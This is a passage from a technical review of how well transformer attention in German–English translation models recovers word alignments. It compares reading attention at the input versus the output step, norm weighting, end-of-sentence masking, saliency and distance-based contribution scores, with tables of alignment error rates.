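If the largest weight at step 2 is on *ein*, output-step reading wrongly links *student* to *ein*, while input-step reading correctly links *a* to *ein*. If the largest weight is on *Schüler*, only output-step reading is correct. A layer can therefore match words almost perfectly and still get a very high error rate, because the wrong reading attaches every link to the neighbouring English word. Ding and colleagues mention that earlier researchers had noticed such "off-by-one" errors in alignments taken from attention.

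Ding and colleagues also gave a reason to distrust the output step. Suppose a German sentence has two possible translations that begin with the same words and then diverge. Where they diverge, the decoder has received the same input in both cases, so its attention is the same. The two possible next words may correspond to different German words, but output-step reading has to link both to the same one. Zenkel and colleagues similarly objected that the attention cannot depend on the word it is supposed to align.

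Reading alignments at the input step avoids this problem because the decoder has already received the word. Kobayashi and colleagues add that the input word is always correct in forced decoding, whereas the decoder may be about to predict a word that differs from the reference translation. *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, also from 2020, independently proposed reading alignments at the input step.

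Measurements by Li and colleagues suggest that wrong or uncertain predictions affect alignment quality. They grouped English words by the probability the model gave them in forced decoding, and found that alignment errors generally became less frequent as the probability rose. However, they extracted the alignments with methods other than attention, and improbable words may simply be harder to align.

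Li and colleagues also divided the English words into those the model predicted mainly from the German sentence and those it predicted mainly from the preceding English. To find each English word's German partner, they blanked out each German word in turn and measured how much the probability of the English word fell. The error rate was 33.9% for words predicted mainly from German and 65.2% for words predicted mainly from English. A model may not need any particular German word to predict *to* after *going*, for example, in which case there is no reason to expect attention at the output step to point to one.

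### Why the layers differ

The better reading depends on the layer. At step 2, the decoder's lowest layer starts from the vector for *a*, and the model predicts *student* from the top layer's output. One would therefore expect early layers to attend mostly to the German counterpart of the input word, and later layers to the counterpart of the word the model is about to predict.

The layer-by-layer results of Kobayashi and colleagues fit this expectation. Errors tend to be lower in the early layers at the input step and in the later layers at the output step. With eight heads, the best layer at the input step was layer 2 or 3. At the output step, it was layer 4 or 5 for weights and layer 5 for norms.

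This helps to explain a puzzling result from 2019. Li and colleagues measured the error rate of raw weights in each layer of a six-layer German–English model, apparently at the output step:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AER | 88.4% | 72.1% | 56.7% | 54.0% | 82.4% | 94.0% |

They suggested that the lower layers were still building a representation of each word. But these layers may also have found the right German words for the preceding English word. The only layer of a one-layer model had an error rate of 48.6%, far below the 88.4% of the first layer here. This makes sense because a single layer has to find the German source of the next word, while a deeper model can do this in later layers.

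The reading step doesn't explain the poor results in layers 5 and 6, where output-step reading should work well. Li and colleagues proposed that attention in high layers captures more complicated relations than links between single words. Even in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments, the best output-step layer was not the last one.

### Error rates for weights and norms

The table gives the error rate of the best layer in each setting, averaged over five seeds:

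| Model and reading | Attention weights | Weighted norms | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four heads, output step | 47.7% | 41.4% | 6.3 |
| Four heads, input step | 29.8% | 25.0% | 4.8 |
| Eight heads, output step | 49.3% | 43.4% | 5.9 |
| Eight heads, input step | 38.7% | 26.3% | 12.4 |

The best result in the table comes from reading attention at the input step and weighting it by norms. In the four-head model, even raw weights at the input step do much better than norm-weighted scores at the output step (29.8% against 41.4%), because correcting for vector length doesn't make up for assigning the attention to the wrong English word.

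Most layers are far worse than the best one. In the eight-head model, the average over all six layers was 70.4% for weights and 63.2% for norms at the output step, and 76.6% and 59.9% at the input step. Reading raw weights at the input step therefore improves the best layer but makes the average worse, as one would expect if only the early layers attend to the counterpart of the input word.

The results also vary between seeds. At the output step with eight heads, the standard deviation over seeds was 1.2 points for the weights' best layer and 0.8 for the norms'. At the input step, it was 8.9 for weights and 1.9 for norms. The two scores come from the same five models, so the reduction, which averaged 12.4 points, must have a standard deviation of at least 7.0 (8.9 − 1.9). Norm weighting must have prevented a very bad alignment in some of the models and probably made a modest difference in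 others.

Doubling the number of heads from four to eight raised the input-step error from 29.8% to 38.7% for raw weights, but only from 25.0% to 26.3% for norms. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the larger model has more heads that don't capture reasonable alignments. With raw weights, these heads count as much as good ones, but with norms, any that add only short vectors count for less. This could explain why norm weighting helps more with eight heads, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of unequal heads from that of the end-of-sentence token.

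### How much each change contributes

Switching from raw weights read at the output step to norm-weighted scores read at the input step lowers the error by about the same amount in both models (22.7 points with four heads and 23.0 with eight), but the share due to each change is very different. With four heads, changing the reading step first lowers the error by 17.9 points, from 47.7% to 29.8%, and then adding norm weighting lowers it by another 4.8. With eight heads, the same two changes lower it by 10.6 and 12.4 points.

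The split also depends on which change comes first:

| Model | Order of changes | Reduction from reading step | Reduction from norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four heads | reading step, then norms | 17.9 | 4.8 |
| Four heads | norms, then reading step | 16.4 | 6.3 |
| Eight heads | reading step, then norms | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| Eight heads | norms, then reading step | 17.1 | 5.9 |

Depending on which change comes first, the reading step accounts for 72% to 79% of the total with four heads and 46% to 74% with eight. The wide range with eight heads comes mainly from the 38.7% for raw weights at the input step, which also varied most between seeds. Norm weighting helped in all four comparisons, but its effect was larger than that of the reading step only in the eight-head model when the reading step changes first.

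These subtractions compare the best layer at each step, which is an early layer at the input step and a later one at the output step. The reduction attributed to the reading step therefore includes a change of layer. For a single early layer, reading the same scores one step later can have a much larger effect.

### Comparison with aligners and gradients

Kobayashi and colleagues compare their results with published error rates for three other methods on the same gold links. Two of these are statistical aligners, which learn from parallel text which words tend to translate each other, without hand-made links. Zenkel and colleagues reported error rates of 28.4% for fast_align and 21.0% for GIZA++, which uses a more elaborate model. The norm-based alignment from the four-head model falls between them at 25.0%.

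The third method, SmoothGrad, measures how strongly a small change to a German word's vector would affect the probability of the English word. A single measurement is noisy, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to the vectors, in this case 30 times, and averages the results. When Ding and colleagues applied it to a translation model of the same design, the error rate was 36.4%. Without smoothing, the formula they proposed had an error rate of 77.7%. They chose the amount of noise using 30 of the test sentences, which may have made the 36.4% slightly too low.

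In the four-head model, raw weights at the input step already have a lower error rate (29.8%) than SmoothGrad and come within 1.4 points of fast_align. The claim that attention fails to capture alignment was therefore mistaken for this model, even when vector lengths are ignored. In the eight-head model, raw weights at the input step are slightly worse than SmoothGrad (38.7%), but norm weighting brings the error below that of fast_align.

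The lead over fast_align is too small to mean much, because fast_align's error rate depends on the setup. Li and colleagues measured 26.6% on the German–English gold links, lower than the 28.4% in the comparison. Zenkel and colleagues gave both statistical aligners the test sentences along with the training data, which is legitimate because the aligners never see the gold links. When Ding and colleagues trained fast_align without the test sentences, as one would have to do to align new text immediately, its error rate rose to 30.8%.

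*Is Prosody Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of how speech melody compares across languages, aligned the 508 sentence pairs in the same test set with fast_align in both directions and merged the results. Merging them with grow-diag, a common method, gave an error rate of 37.4%, while Zenkel and colleagues had reported 27.0% with the same aligner and merging method. Differences in training text or preparation could explain this discrepancy, and they make a gap of 3 or 4 points between results from different papers hard to interpret.

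The studies also differ in how they turn links between subword pieces into links between words. Kobayashi and colleagues combine the scores of a word's pieces before choosing a partner. Zenkel and colleagues, and later Ding and colleagues, choose a partner for each piece and then link two words if any of their pieces are linked. This can give an English word several German partners, which the highest-score rule on whole words can't do. Kobayashi and colleagues' own comparison of weights with norms doesn't have these differences, so it is better evidence about norm weighting than their comparison with other methods.

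All of these norm results are for German to English. Ding and colleagues found that raw weights also align poorly in other language pairs. In the final layer of their models, the error rate was 53.4% for German to English, 48.7% for French to English and 51.6% for Romanian to English. Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether norms would reduce the error by a similar amount in other pairs. Word order might matter, for example, because it determines how often neighbouring English words align with neighbouring German words.

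### Choosing a layer without gold links

Kobayashi and colleagues chose the best layer using the same gold links they used for scoring, so the best-layer figures are somewhat optimistic. Someone aligning new text usually has no gold links for choosing a layer, and picking one at random would on average give the much higher error rates of the layer means.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested a rule for choosing a layer without gold links, which was to use the layer with the largest average weighted norm. At the input step, this gave an error rate of 25.0% in the four-head model, the same as for the best layer, and 26.5% in the eight-head model, compared with 26.3% for the best layer. The rule must have chosen the best layer, or one almost as good, for nearly every seed.

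At the output step the same rule failed, with error rates of 83.0% for four heads and 83.7% for eight. A layer's average norm doesn't depend on which English word each row is used to align, so the rule selects the same layer for both readings. In the four-head model, the same scores from that layer therefore give an error rate of 25.0% or 83.0%, depending only on which of two consecutive steps is used to align each English word.

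Large norms plausibly indicate a good layer, because a layer that attends mainly to ordinary German words adds longer vectors than one that attends mainly to the end-of-sentence token, and is more likely to contain usable links. But a vector's length doesn't show whether the German word corresponds to the decoder's input or to its output. The rule only helps choose a layer, so the choice between input and output must already be correct.

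The rule can also be applied to single heads, using only the head with the largest average norm. With eight heads at the input step, this gave an error rate of 24.9%, slightly better than the best whole layer. In the four-head model, it gave between 23.6% and 25.7% for four of the five seeds but 77.5% for the other, which raised the average to about 35%. Choosing a whole layer is safer, since its average error rate of 25.0% is too low to include a failure of that size.

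Norms are only loosely related to alignment quality. For one seed of the eight-head model, Kobayashi and colleagues correlated the average norm of each of the 48 heads with its error rate. At the input step, the rank correlation was −0.26 and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation was −0.50. Heads with larger norms tended to have lower error rates, but the norms rank the heads poorly overall. The rule can still work because it uses only the top-ranked head. At the output step, both correlations were 0.40, so heads with larger norms tended to have higher error rates.

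### The first draft of April 2020

The first draft, *Attention Module is Not Only a Weight*, reported a much larger effect. The best layer had an error rate of 51.9% with raw weights and 28.3% with norms, a reduction of 23.6 points. The averages over all layers were 81.4% with raw weights and 61.6% with norms. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that these results overturned the earlier finding that attention in transformers fails to capture word alignment.

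The draft used the same gold links but a different translation model, with six layers and eight heads. The training data came from the news translation task of the 2016 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues. Their best layer with raw weights had an error rate of 54.0%, close to the draft's 51.9%.

The draft didn't distinguish the two reading steps, and its results don't settle which one it used. The norm results look like input-step reading. Their error rate of 28.3% is close to the later eight-head model's 26.3% at the input step and far from its 43.4% at the output step. The draft also reported that norms helped most in the lower layers, and its example alignment came from layer 2. The raw-weight error rate of 51.9% is closer to the later output-step result (49.3%), but it is also within 1.5 standard deviations of the later input-step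 average (38.7%). It could therefore come from input-step reading of a model whose raw weights happened to align badly.

The draft's reduction of 23.6 points is almost twice the largest reduction from norm weighting in the final version with the reading step held fixed, and about as large as the final version's total reduction from changing both the weighting and the reading step. The final version's range of 4.8 to 12.4 points is the better estimate of norm weighting's effect in these German–English models.

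## Other ways to get better alignments from the same attention

Kobayashi and colleagues attribute norm weighting's gain mainly to the end-of-sentence token, which gets large attention weights but has a short vector. A simpler correction might therefore be to ignore this token and leave the other weights unchanged. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) tried a very similar method on the same German–English test. In a model with four heads per layer, it lowered the error slightly more than norm weighting did.

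### Masking the last two tokens

Ferrando and Costa-jussà built on Kobayashi and colleagues' code and used the same gold links and model size. After training, they set the attention weights on the source sentence's final punctuation mark and end-of-sentence token to zero. They then aligned each English word with the German token that had the highest remaining weight.

They also tried giving the heads unequal influence. For each head, they computed how strongly the probability of the English word responds to small changes in the head's value vectors, and they weighted the head by its share of the total. The table shows the error rates next to those of Kobayashi and colleagues:

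| Score | AER, input step | AER, output step |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 29.8% | 47.7% |
| Attention weights, heads weighted by importance | 27.1% | 47.6% |
| Weighted norms | 25.0% | 41.4% |
| Attention weights, last two tokens masked | 23.5% | 39.3% |
| Attention weights, masked and heads weighted | 22.1% | 38.5% |

The mask beats norm weighting by 1.5 points at the input step and 2.1 at the output step. These gaps are only about 1 to 1.5 times the standard deviation between seeds, so it is safer to say the mask is at least as good as norm weighting than to say it is better. Special tokens and final punctuation could therefore account for all of norm weighting's gain in this model. Weighting the heads helps at the input step but does almost nothing at the output step.

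Within a single head, masking is an extreme form of norm weighting, because it multiplies each weight by 0 or 1 instead of by the vector's length. But with masking, someone has to choose which tokens get the 0. In one of Ferrando and Costa-jussà's five trained models, the final punctuation mark served the usual role of the end-of-sentence token and had the near-zero vectors. Norm weighting automatically shrinks the punctuation mark's weight in that case, while a mask on the end-of-sentence token alone would have left it unchanged.

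When a layer has several heads, it also matters how one removes a token. Suppose two heads give these weights for the English word *home*:

| | End-of-sentence token | *nach* | *Hause* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Head 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With the first column set to zero, *Hause* scores higher than *nach*, 0.51 to 0.43. If each head's remaining weights are first rescaled to sum to 1, *nach* scores higher, 1.19 to 0.81, because rescaling turns head 1's tiny margin in favor of *nach* into a large one. Setting the weights to zero without rescaling keeps such a head's contribution small, much as norm weighting does.

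The comparison omits the eight-head model, where norm weighting had its largest effect (12.4 points at the input step). It also doesn't combine the mask with norms, so it doesn't show whether the lengths of ordinary words' vectors still help once the two tokens are masked. The mask also has drawbacks. It forces every English word to have a link and, if applied literally, prevents the English full stop from linking to the German one. The low error rates already include any errors these restrictions cause.

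### Removing the token before training

Zenkel and colleagues had already removed the end-of-sentence token in 2019, both during and after training. In the sentence they examined, their model attended mainly to the final punctuation mark instead. This suggests that when a model can't put spare attention on one token, it may put it on another, which is a reason to mask tokens only after training. Raw weights averaged over all heads and layers gave an error rate of 66.5% from German to English, but this figure doesn't measure the harm done by punctuation, because some of the error must come from mixing good and bad layers and from reading the weights at the output step.

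One method adds an extra attention layer on top of the decoder. An ordinary decoder layer adds its input vector back to the attention output, so it can still predict a word when attention contributes nothing. The extra layer has no such connection and must predict the next word from a weighted mix of source vectors alone, which makes attention to an empty token useless. This change lowered the alignment error rate to 31.5%.

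Zenkel and colleagues then adjusted the extra layer's attention weights for each English word by gradient descent to make that word more probable. Three steps brought the error down to 26.6%. The same procedure gave 65.9% when it started from random weights, and different random starts led to different alignments. The result evidently depended heavily on the starting weights, and making the English word more probable wasn't enough to pick out the right German word.

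The other two studies of 2019 don't say how they treated special tokens. Li and colleagues summed the raw weights of all heads in a layer and compared the result with a simple baseline that uses pointwise mutual information to link words that often occur in the same sentence pairs. For German to English, the baseline had an error rate of 53.0%, slightly below the 54.0% of the best layer in their six-layer model. For Chinese to English, three of the six layers beat the baseline, the best by about 20 points. The German results therefore gave them reason to be pessimistic about attention, but they didn't test a mask or, apparently, the input step.

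Ding and colleagues mention earlier work in which transformers put much of their attention on the last source token. Their own measurements fit this. The transformer's attention was more concentrated than an older convolutional model's (an entropy of 1.73 against 2.09), yet it gave more alignment errors. They suggest that much of the weight may be concentrated in the wrong place, but they didn't remove the last token to test this and instead argued for abandoning attention weights altogether.

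### Saliency and blanking words out

Ding and colleagues' alternative starts from the output. Let $e_j$ be the embedding of German word $j$ (the vector with which the word enters the model) and $p_i$ the probability that the model gives to English word $i$. The saliency of the German word is

$$\psi_{ij} = \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial e_j} \cdot e_j .$$

The gradient gives the effect of a small change to the embedding, and the dot product extrapolates this to estimate how much the English word's probability would fall if $e_j$ were zero. Unlike an attention weight at the output step, this estimate depends on the English word being aligned, even when the model hasn't yet received that word as input.

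Li and colleagues measured this fall directly by replacing each German word's embedding with zeros. Over all words, the error rate was 42.8%, about 11 points lower than with their best attention layer. The straight-line estimate is much less reliable. In the transformer, Ding and colleagues' formula beat attention only when they used SmoothGrad to average over noisy inputs (36.4% error). They conclude that a transformer is so nonlinear that the slope at one point is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. Adding the same noise to attention weights didn't help (55.8%, against 53.4% without noise), so smoothing alone doesn't explain the improvement.

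An earlier version of saliency used the size of the gradient but ignored its sign. Ding and colleagues object that people link words that support a translation, not words that count against it. In one sentence, the German *nur* ("only") had a strong negative effect on the prediction of *should*. The unsigned score was high for this pair, although the reference translation leaves *nur* untranslated. With smoothed scores, keeping the sign lowered the convolutional model's error rate from 40.7% to 27.3%, but it didn't change the transformer's error rate for German to English.

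Saliency's lead over attention also depended on which layer the attention came from. Ding and colleagues used the transformer's final layer, which is a poor choice. *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports an error rate of 33.3% for raw weights from the second-to-last layer, still read at the output step. That is better than smoothed saliency, and the same holds in five of the six translation directions between English and German, French or Romanian. Attention also needs less computation. It takes one run of the model per sentence pair, whereas saliency takes 30 runs forwards and backwards, and blanking takes one run per source word plus one for the full sentence.

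### Raw weights at the input step

Chen and colleagues averaged the raw weights over the heads of one layer and read them at the input step. They also trained a second model in the opposite direction for each language pair and merged the two sets of links with grow-diag, which starts from links found in both directions and adds neighbouring ones.

The table gives error rates after merging. The output-step figures come from layer 5 of six and the input-step figures from layer 3:

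| Language pair | Raw weights, output step | Raw weights, input step | GIZA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 28.1% | 17.9% | 17.8% |
| French–English | 16.0% | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| Romanian–English | 30.9% | 23.9% | 26.0% |
| Chinese–English | 28.9% | 20.2% | 18.5% |

Changing the step and layer lowers the error by 7 to 10 points in all four language pairs. Raw weights then come close to GIZA++, the stronger of the two standard statistical aligners, and beat it for Romanian. Chen and colleagues conclude that attention weights from the right step and layer are sufficient for accurate alignments.

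Without merging, Chen and colleagues' German-to-English error rate with raw weights was 20.9%. Kobayashi and colleagues got 25.0% with norms and 29.8% with raw weights at the same step. The 8.9-point gap between the raw-weight results is surprising, because both teams used small models of similar design and the same gold links. The end-of-sentence token may explain much of it. Chen and colleagues don't mention this token, and if they scored only the actual source words, they in effect masked it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's mask closes 6.3 points of the gap. Differences in training or in the handling of word pieces could account for the rest. Even GIZA++, which doesn't depend on a translation model, has different error rates in different papers, with 18.8% in Chen and colleagues' results and 21.0% in Zenkel and colleagues'.

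The choice of layer remains essential. When Chen and colleagues averaged the input-step weights over all six layers, the German-to-English error rate was 54.7%. The single layers ranged from 20.9% to 81.5%:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AER, input step | 31.5% | 22.7% | 20.9% | 55.7% | 80.5% | 81.5% |

Chen and colleagues choose the best layer without gold links, by assuming that two models trained in opposite directions should agree about which words correspond. For each of the 36 combinations of a layer from one model and a layer from the other, they computed the AER with one model's links in place of the gold links, then chose the combination with the lowest value. For German and English, this was layer 3 in both models (34.2%), and layer 3 also proved best in both directions when they checked against the human links. The second-best combination (34.6%)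 paired layer 3 with layer 2, so choosing it would have done little harm. Kobayashi and colleagues' method of choosing the layer with the largest average weighted norm requires only one model, while the agreement method requires two but no norms.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a decoder vector represents the current input word or the output word about to be predicted. They trained a small network to map each layer's vectors back to word embeddings, then checked whether the nearest embedding in the sentence was the right one. The nearest embedding matched the input word more than 98% of the time in every layer. For the output word, the best layer reached 83.5%. This favors taking a word's alignment from the step where it is the input, for a reason unrelated to vector lengths.

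The layers that align the input and output words change during training. Early on, layers 3 and 4 aligned the input word, and layers 5 and 6 aligned the output word. As translation improved, layer 4 shifted towards aligning the output word, and layers 1 and 2 began to align the input word. A layer that gives good alignments in one model may therefore give poor ones in another, or in the same model earlier in training.

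Chen and colleagues added an alignment module, which requires extra training and increases the number of parameters by 1.4%. It learns from the merged input-step links and leaves the translation model unchanged. After merging, its error rate for German and English was 15.4%, and it beat GIZA++ in all four language pairs. In a translation task where a dictionary prescribes certain words, better alignments also gave slightly better translations. The BLEU score from German to English was 33.7 with output-step links, 34.3 with input-step links and 34.8 with the module.

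### Why the model attends to the end of the sentence

Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that attention to the last tokens, which masking treats as noise, has a function. A decoder layer adds the attention output to a vector that represents the target prefix, the translation so far. If most of the attention goes to a token with a near-zero vector, the layer adds little information from the source sentence, and the prediction depends mostly on the prefix. The model can therefore adjust how much it uses the source for each word. This is the "no-op" reading that Clark and colleagues proposed for attention to [SEP] in BERT, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà give the no-op a more specific purpose.

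To measure what a prediction depends on, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added slight random noise to the source embeddings and left the prefix alone. The variance of the English word's probability over many noisy copies is the source contribution:

$$C_S(y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \hat{x}^{\,n}) - \bar{P}\big)^2 .$$

Here $\hat{x}^{\,n}$ is the $n$-th noisy source sentence, $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, and $\bar{P}$ is the average probability. Adding noise to the prefix instead of the source gives the prefix contribution.

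A sentence from a parliamentary speech illustrates the result. The speaker greets the *ladies and gentlemen* present and wishes to *begin by thanking Mr Burtone for his report*. The prefix mattered a lot for *gentlemen*, which follows almost automatically from *ladies and*. *By* depended on *begin*, and *for* depended on *thanking*. In these cases the model also attended heavily to the last source tokens. The first piece of the rare name *Burtone* depended almost entirely on the German source.

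Ferrando and Costa-jussà counted how often, over the whole test set, an English word gave more than half of its attention to the last two tokens. The share was 49.1% for prepositions and similar words, but 12.4% for verbs and 6.8% for numbers. They read this as a difference between function words and content words. The figures only partly fit this reading, because determiners (9.4%) and auxiliary verbs (4.5%) are function words with low shares, while nouns are content words with a share of 24%. Some of the nouns may be later pieces of split words, which the model can complete from the first piece.

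The mechanism is plausible, since a weighted sum of near-zero vectors can't contribute much. Its purpose is less certain, because the evidence that attention matches prefix dependence comes mostly from one worked example and the word classes. Also, by layer 5, the vector that an upper layer adds back already contains source information from four lower layers, so the prediction can still depend on the source when that layer skips it.

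Even if the account is right, masking can't fix every error. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that links to the last two tokens made up 60.6% of the best layer's errors at the output step and 38.7% at the input step. Yet masking lowered the AER by only about a fifth in both cases, which suggests that the second choice was often wrong too. Li and colleagues' results point to another limit. Words that the model predicted mainly from the prefix had much worse alignments than the rest, but fast_align, which doesn't use the translation model, also did worse on them (38.5% against 22.6%), partly because these words often have no clear German counterpart.

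### Agreement with annotators and faithfulness to the model

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, doubted that attention plays the role of a word alignment. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) reports a distinction that explains why. An alignment model identifies translation equivalents, while attention is used to predict the next word, so a score can describe either one well and still describe the other poorly.

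Attention read at the input step can match the annotation without explaining the prediction. When the decoder has received *student* and attends to *Schüler*, the link is correct, but the attention comes too late to help choose *student*. In forced decoding, the model didn't choose the word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore used the output step for their analysis, despite its higher error rates.

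The reverse can happen with *gentlemen*. An annotator would naturally link it to *Kollegen* in the German *Kolleginnen und Kollegen*. But if the model predicted *gentlemen* from *ladies and*, a faithful score should be low for *Kollegen*, and the missing link counts as an error in the AER.

A ranking of alignment methods obtained on reference translations may not hold for a model's own translations. On Chinese–English reference translations, Li and colleagues got a lower error rate from a small alignment model trained on fast_align's links (38.9%) than from blanking words out (41.8%). They then had people align the translation model's own translations of 200 sentences, and the order reversed. Blanking had an error rate of 20.4% and the trained alignment model 29.8%. Both tests measure agreement with people, so neither proves faithfulness.

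Alignment errors also went along with prediction errors in Li and colleagues' German–English model, which failed to rank the reference word first 35.6% of the time when the links from blanking were wrong, compared with 23.6% when they were right. Difficult words could cause both kinds of error, so this doesn't establish that bad alignment leads to bad translation. Ding and colleagues advise against using word alignment to compare saliency methods, because the correct links are too ambiguous. They suggest tasks with a clearer answer, such as subject–verb agreement.

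This matters little to someone who only needs alignment links, for whom masking two tokens is an easy substitute for norm weighting. Zouhar and Pylypenko (2021), in *Leveraging Neural Machine Translation for Word Alignment*, fed alignment scores from several sources, including attention and the model's output probabilities, into a small network and got their best results from the combination. But masking and norm weighting differ as descriptions of the model. Suppose a head puts 95% of its attention on the end-of-sentence token. Masking that token aligns the word with whichever token has the next-highest weight, however small. Norm weighting may choose the same token, but if the norms are small for every token, they also show that the head took very little from the source sentence. The highest-score rule discards that information, so the alignment error rate can't reflect it.

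## Later contribution scores and newer translation models

Weighted norms ignore the direction of a token's vector. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) replaced the norm with a distance that takes direction into account. On the German–English test, this score had an error rate 2.6 points lower than that of weighted norms. In a later test on Mamba, an architecture without attention, both scores gave far better alignments than the model's nearest equivalent of attention weights, but the norm-based score usually did better than the distance-based one. Recent work on alignment in decoder-only language models, now central to machine translation, mostly uses raw weights.

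### Distance in place of length

The distance score is part of a method called ALTI+, which extends an earlier method for encoders to full translation models. It starts from the same decomposition of the attention block as before, including the residual connection and layer normalization. Let $y$ be the block's output at one position and $t_j$ the part of it that comes from token $j$. ALTI+ computes the Manhattan distance between them, $\|y - t_j\|_1$, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all dimensions. The token's contribution is then

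$$\frac{\max\big(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - t_j\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - t_k\|_1\big)} .$$

Since $\|y\|_1$ is the distance from zero to the output, the numerator measures how much closer $t_j$ is to the output than zero is. A token whose vector is no closer to the output than zero is gets a contribution of 0. The denominator makes the contributions sum to 1.

In this invented example, the model is aligning *home*. Two German words each contribute a vector to the output, and the residual connection adds the decoder's own vector. If we ignore layer normalization, the output is the sum of these three vectors, (3, 3), so $\|y\|_1$ is 6.

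| Part of the output | Vector | Length | Distance from output | 6 − distance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *fahren* | (−3, 0) | 3.00 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| *Hause* | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| decoder's own vector | (5, 2) | 5.39 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |

The vector for *fahren* is more than twice as long as the one for *Hause*, so scoring by norm links *home* to *fahren*. But the *fahren* vector points away from the output in the first dimension and adds nothing in the second. The distance score therefore gives *fahren* a score of zero and links *home* to *Hause*.

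In each dimension, an entry of $t_j$ with the same sign as the output's entry raises the numerator by its full size, up to the size of the output's entry. Any excess lowers the numerator, as does an entry with the opposite sign. In the example, the decoder's vector has a first entry of 5 and the output's is 3, so the excess reduces the decoder's score. A very long vector can therefore score poorly even if it points in the right direction, whereas the projection score that Cunningham and Muça Cirone applied to Llama keeps growing with length.

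The distance score also depends on the residual connection, which does not affect the ranking by norm. Without the decoder's own vector, the output in the example would be (−2, 1), and *fahren* would rank above *Hause* by distance as well as by norm. The same two source vectors can therefore produce different links, depending on what the decoder's vector encodes about the translation so far.

### Error rates beside weights and norms

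Ferrando and colleagues computed error rates for the fifth layer of a six-layer German–English model, using the 508 hand-aligned sentence pairs and five random seeds:

| Score | AER | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7% | 1.7 |
| Weighted norms | 41.4% | 1.4 |
| Norms after layer normalization | 42.5% | 0.8 |
| Distance | 38.8% | 1.3 |

The first two rows of the table exactly match the output-step results of Kobayashi and colleagues, including the standard deviations that Ferrando and Costa-jussà quote for them. These rows were probably carried over from the 2020 results, so the table shouldn't count as an independent replication of the gain from norm weighting.

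The third row uses the 2021 extension of the norm score. Since the residual connection can't change how the source words are ranked, the 1.1-point difference from plain norms must come from layer normalization or from chance variation between trained models. Including more of the block's computation in the score didn't improve the alignments as long as the score was still a vector length.

The distance score improved them, but masking the last two source tokens alone lowered raw weights to 39.3% at the same step. Ferrando and colleagues observe that the end-of-sentence token gets large attention weights but contributes almost nothing by distance. The distance score may therefore help mostly by removing the same tokens as the mask, and direction among ordinary words may add little. The table has no row combining distance with a mask, which would separate the two effects, and no input-step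 results.

### Following contributions through several layers

A score for a single layer links an English word to a position in the encoder's output, but not exactly to the German word at that position, because the vector there contains information from the whole sentence. Ferrando and colleagues estimate that in their German–English model, on average, only 41% of the vector at a position comes from the token at that position. In M2M, a model for 100 languages with 12 encoder layers, the figure was above 47%.

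ALTI+ accounts for this by following contributions along every path from a source token to the top of the decoder. It multiplies the contributions along each path and adds up the paths, which amounts to multiplying matrices. Let $E$ hold the combined contributions through the encoder. For decoder layer $l$, let $C^l_{\text{source}}$ hold the contributions of the encoder's output and $C^l_{\text{prefix}}$ those of the decoder vectors from the layer below. The relevance of the source tokens after layer $l$ is

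$$R^l = C^l_{\text{source}}\,E + C^l_{\text{prefix}}\,R^{l-1}, \qquad R^1 = C^1_{\text{source}}\,E .$$

Suppose the decoder has only one position so far and the encoder does no mixing. If *Hause* contributes 0.4 to the decoder's vector in layer 1, it can reach layer 2 both directly and through that vector. If its direct contribution in layer 2 is 0.2 and the decoder's vector contributes 0.7, its total contribution is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.48. The second path matters because a layer that uses nothing directly from the source can still pass on source information from a lower layer.

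The 38.8% error rate is for the single-layer score. Ferrando and colleagues used the combined score to measure how much the whole source sentence contributes to a prediction, and didn't test it against gold alignments. They provoked hallucinations (fluent translations unrelated to the source) by inserting an unknown-word token into the partial translation. They counted a translation as a hallucination if its BLEU score was at most 3 with the inserted token and at least 20 without it. The source's total contribution dropped in these cases.

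They also found that the decoder's own vector contributes more to the output when the end-of-sentence token gets more attention, with a high correlation in almost every layer. They take this as proof that the model uses the token to skip the source. The correlation does confirm this mechanism over many sentences, but some of it follows from the arithmetic: attention to a near-zero vector leaves less for the other source tokens, and the contributions must sum to 1. The correlation doesn't establish that the model skips the source because a word needs only the preceding English.

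### Weights, lengths and distances in Mamba

*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) tested lengths and distances on Mamba. Mamba updates a running state token by token, whereas a transformer compares each token with all earlier ones. Writing out Mamba's updates in full gives a matrix, called implicit attention, that shows how much each earlier token affects each later one. Mamba has no separate encoder, so source and translation form a single sequence.

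Pitorro and Treviso derived a contribution vector for every pair of tokens and scored it by its Euclidean length or by the ALTI distance. They fine-tuned models with 130 million and 370 million parameters for translation. The table gives the error rate of the best layer on the same hand-made German–English alignments as before:

| Score | Mamba-1, 130M | Mamba-1, 370M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 370M |
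|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention | 84% | 85% | 84% | 85% |
| Length | 46% | 44% | 49% | 52% |
| Distance | 55% | 54% | 51% | 51% |

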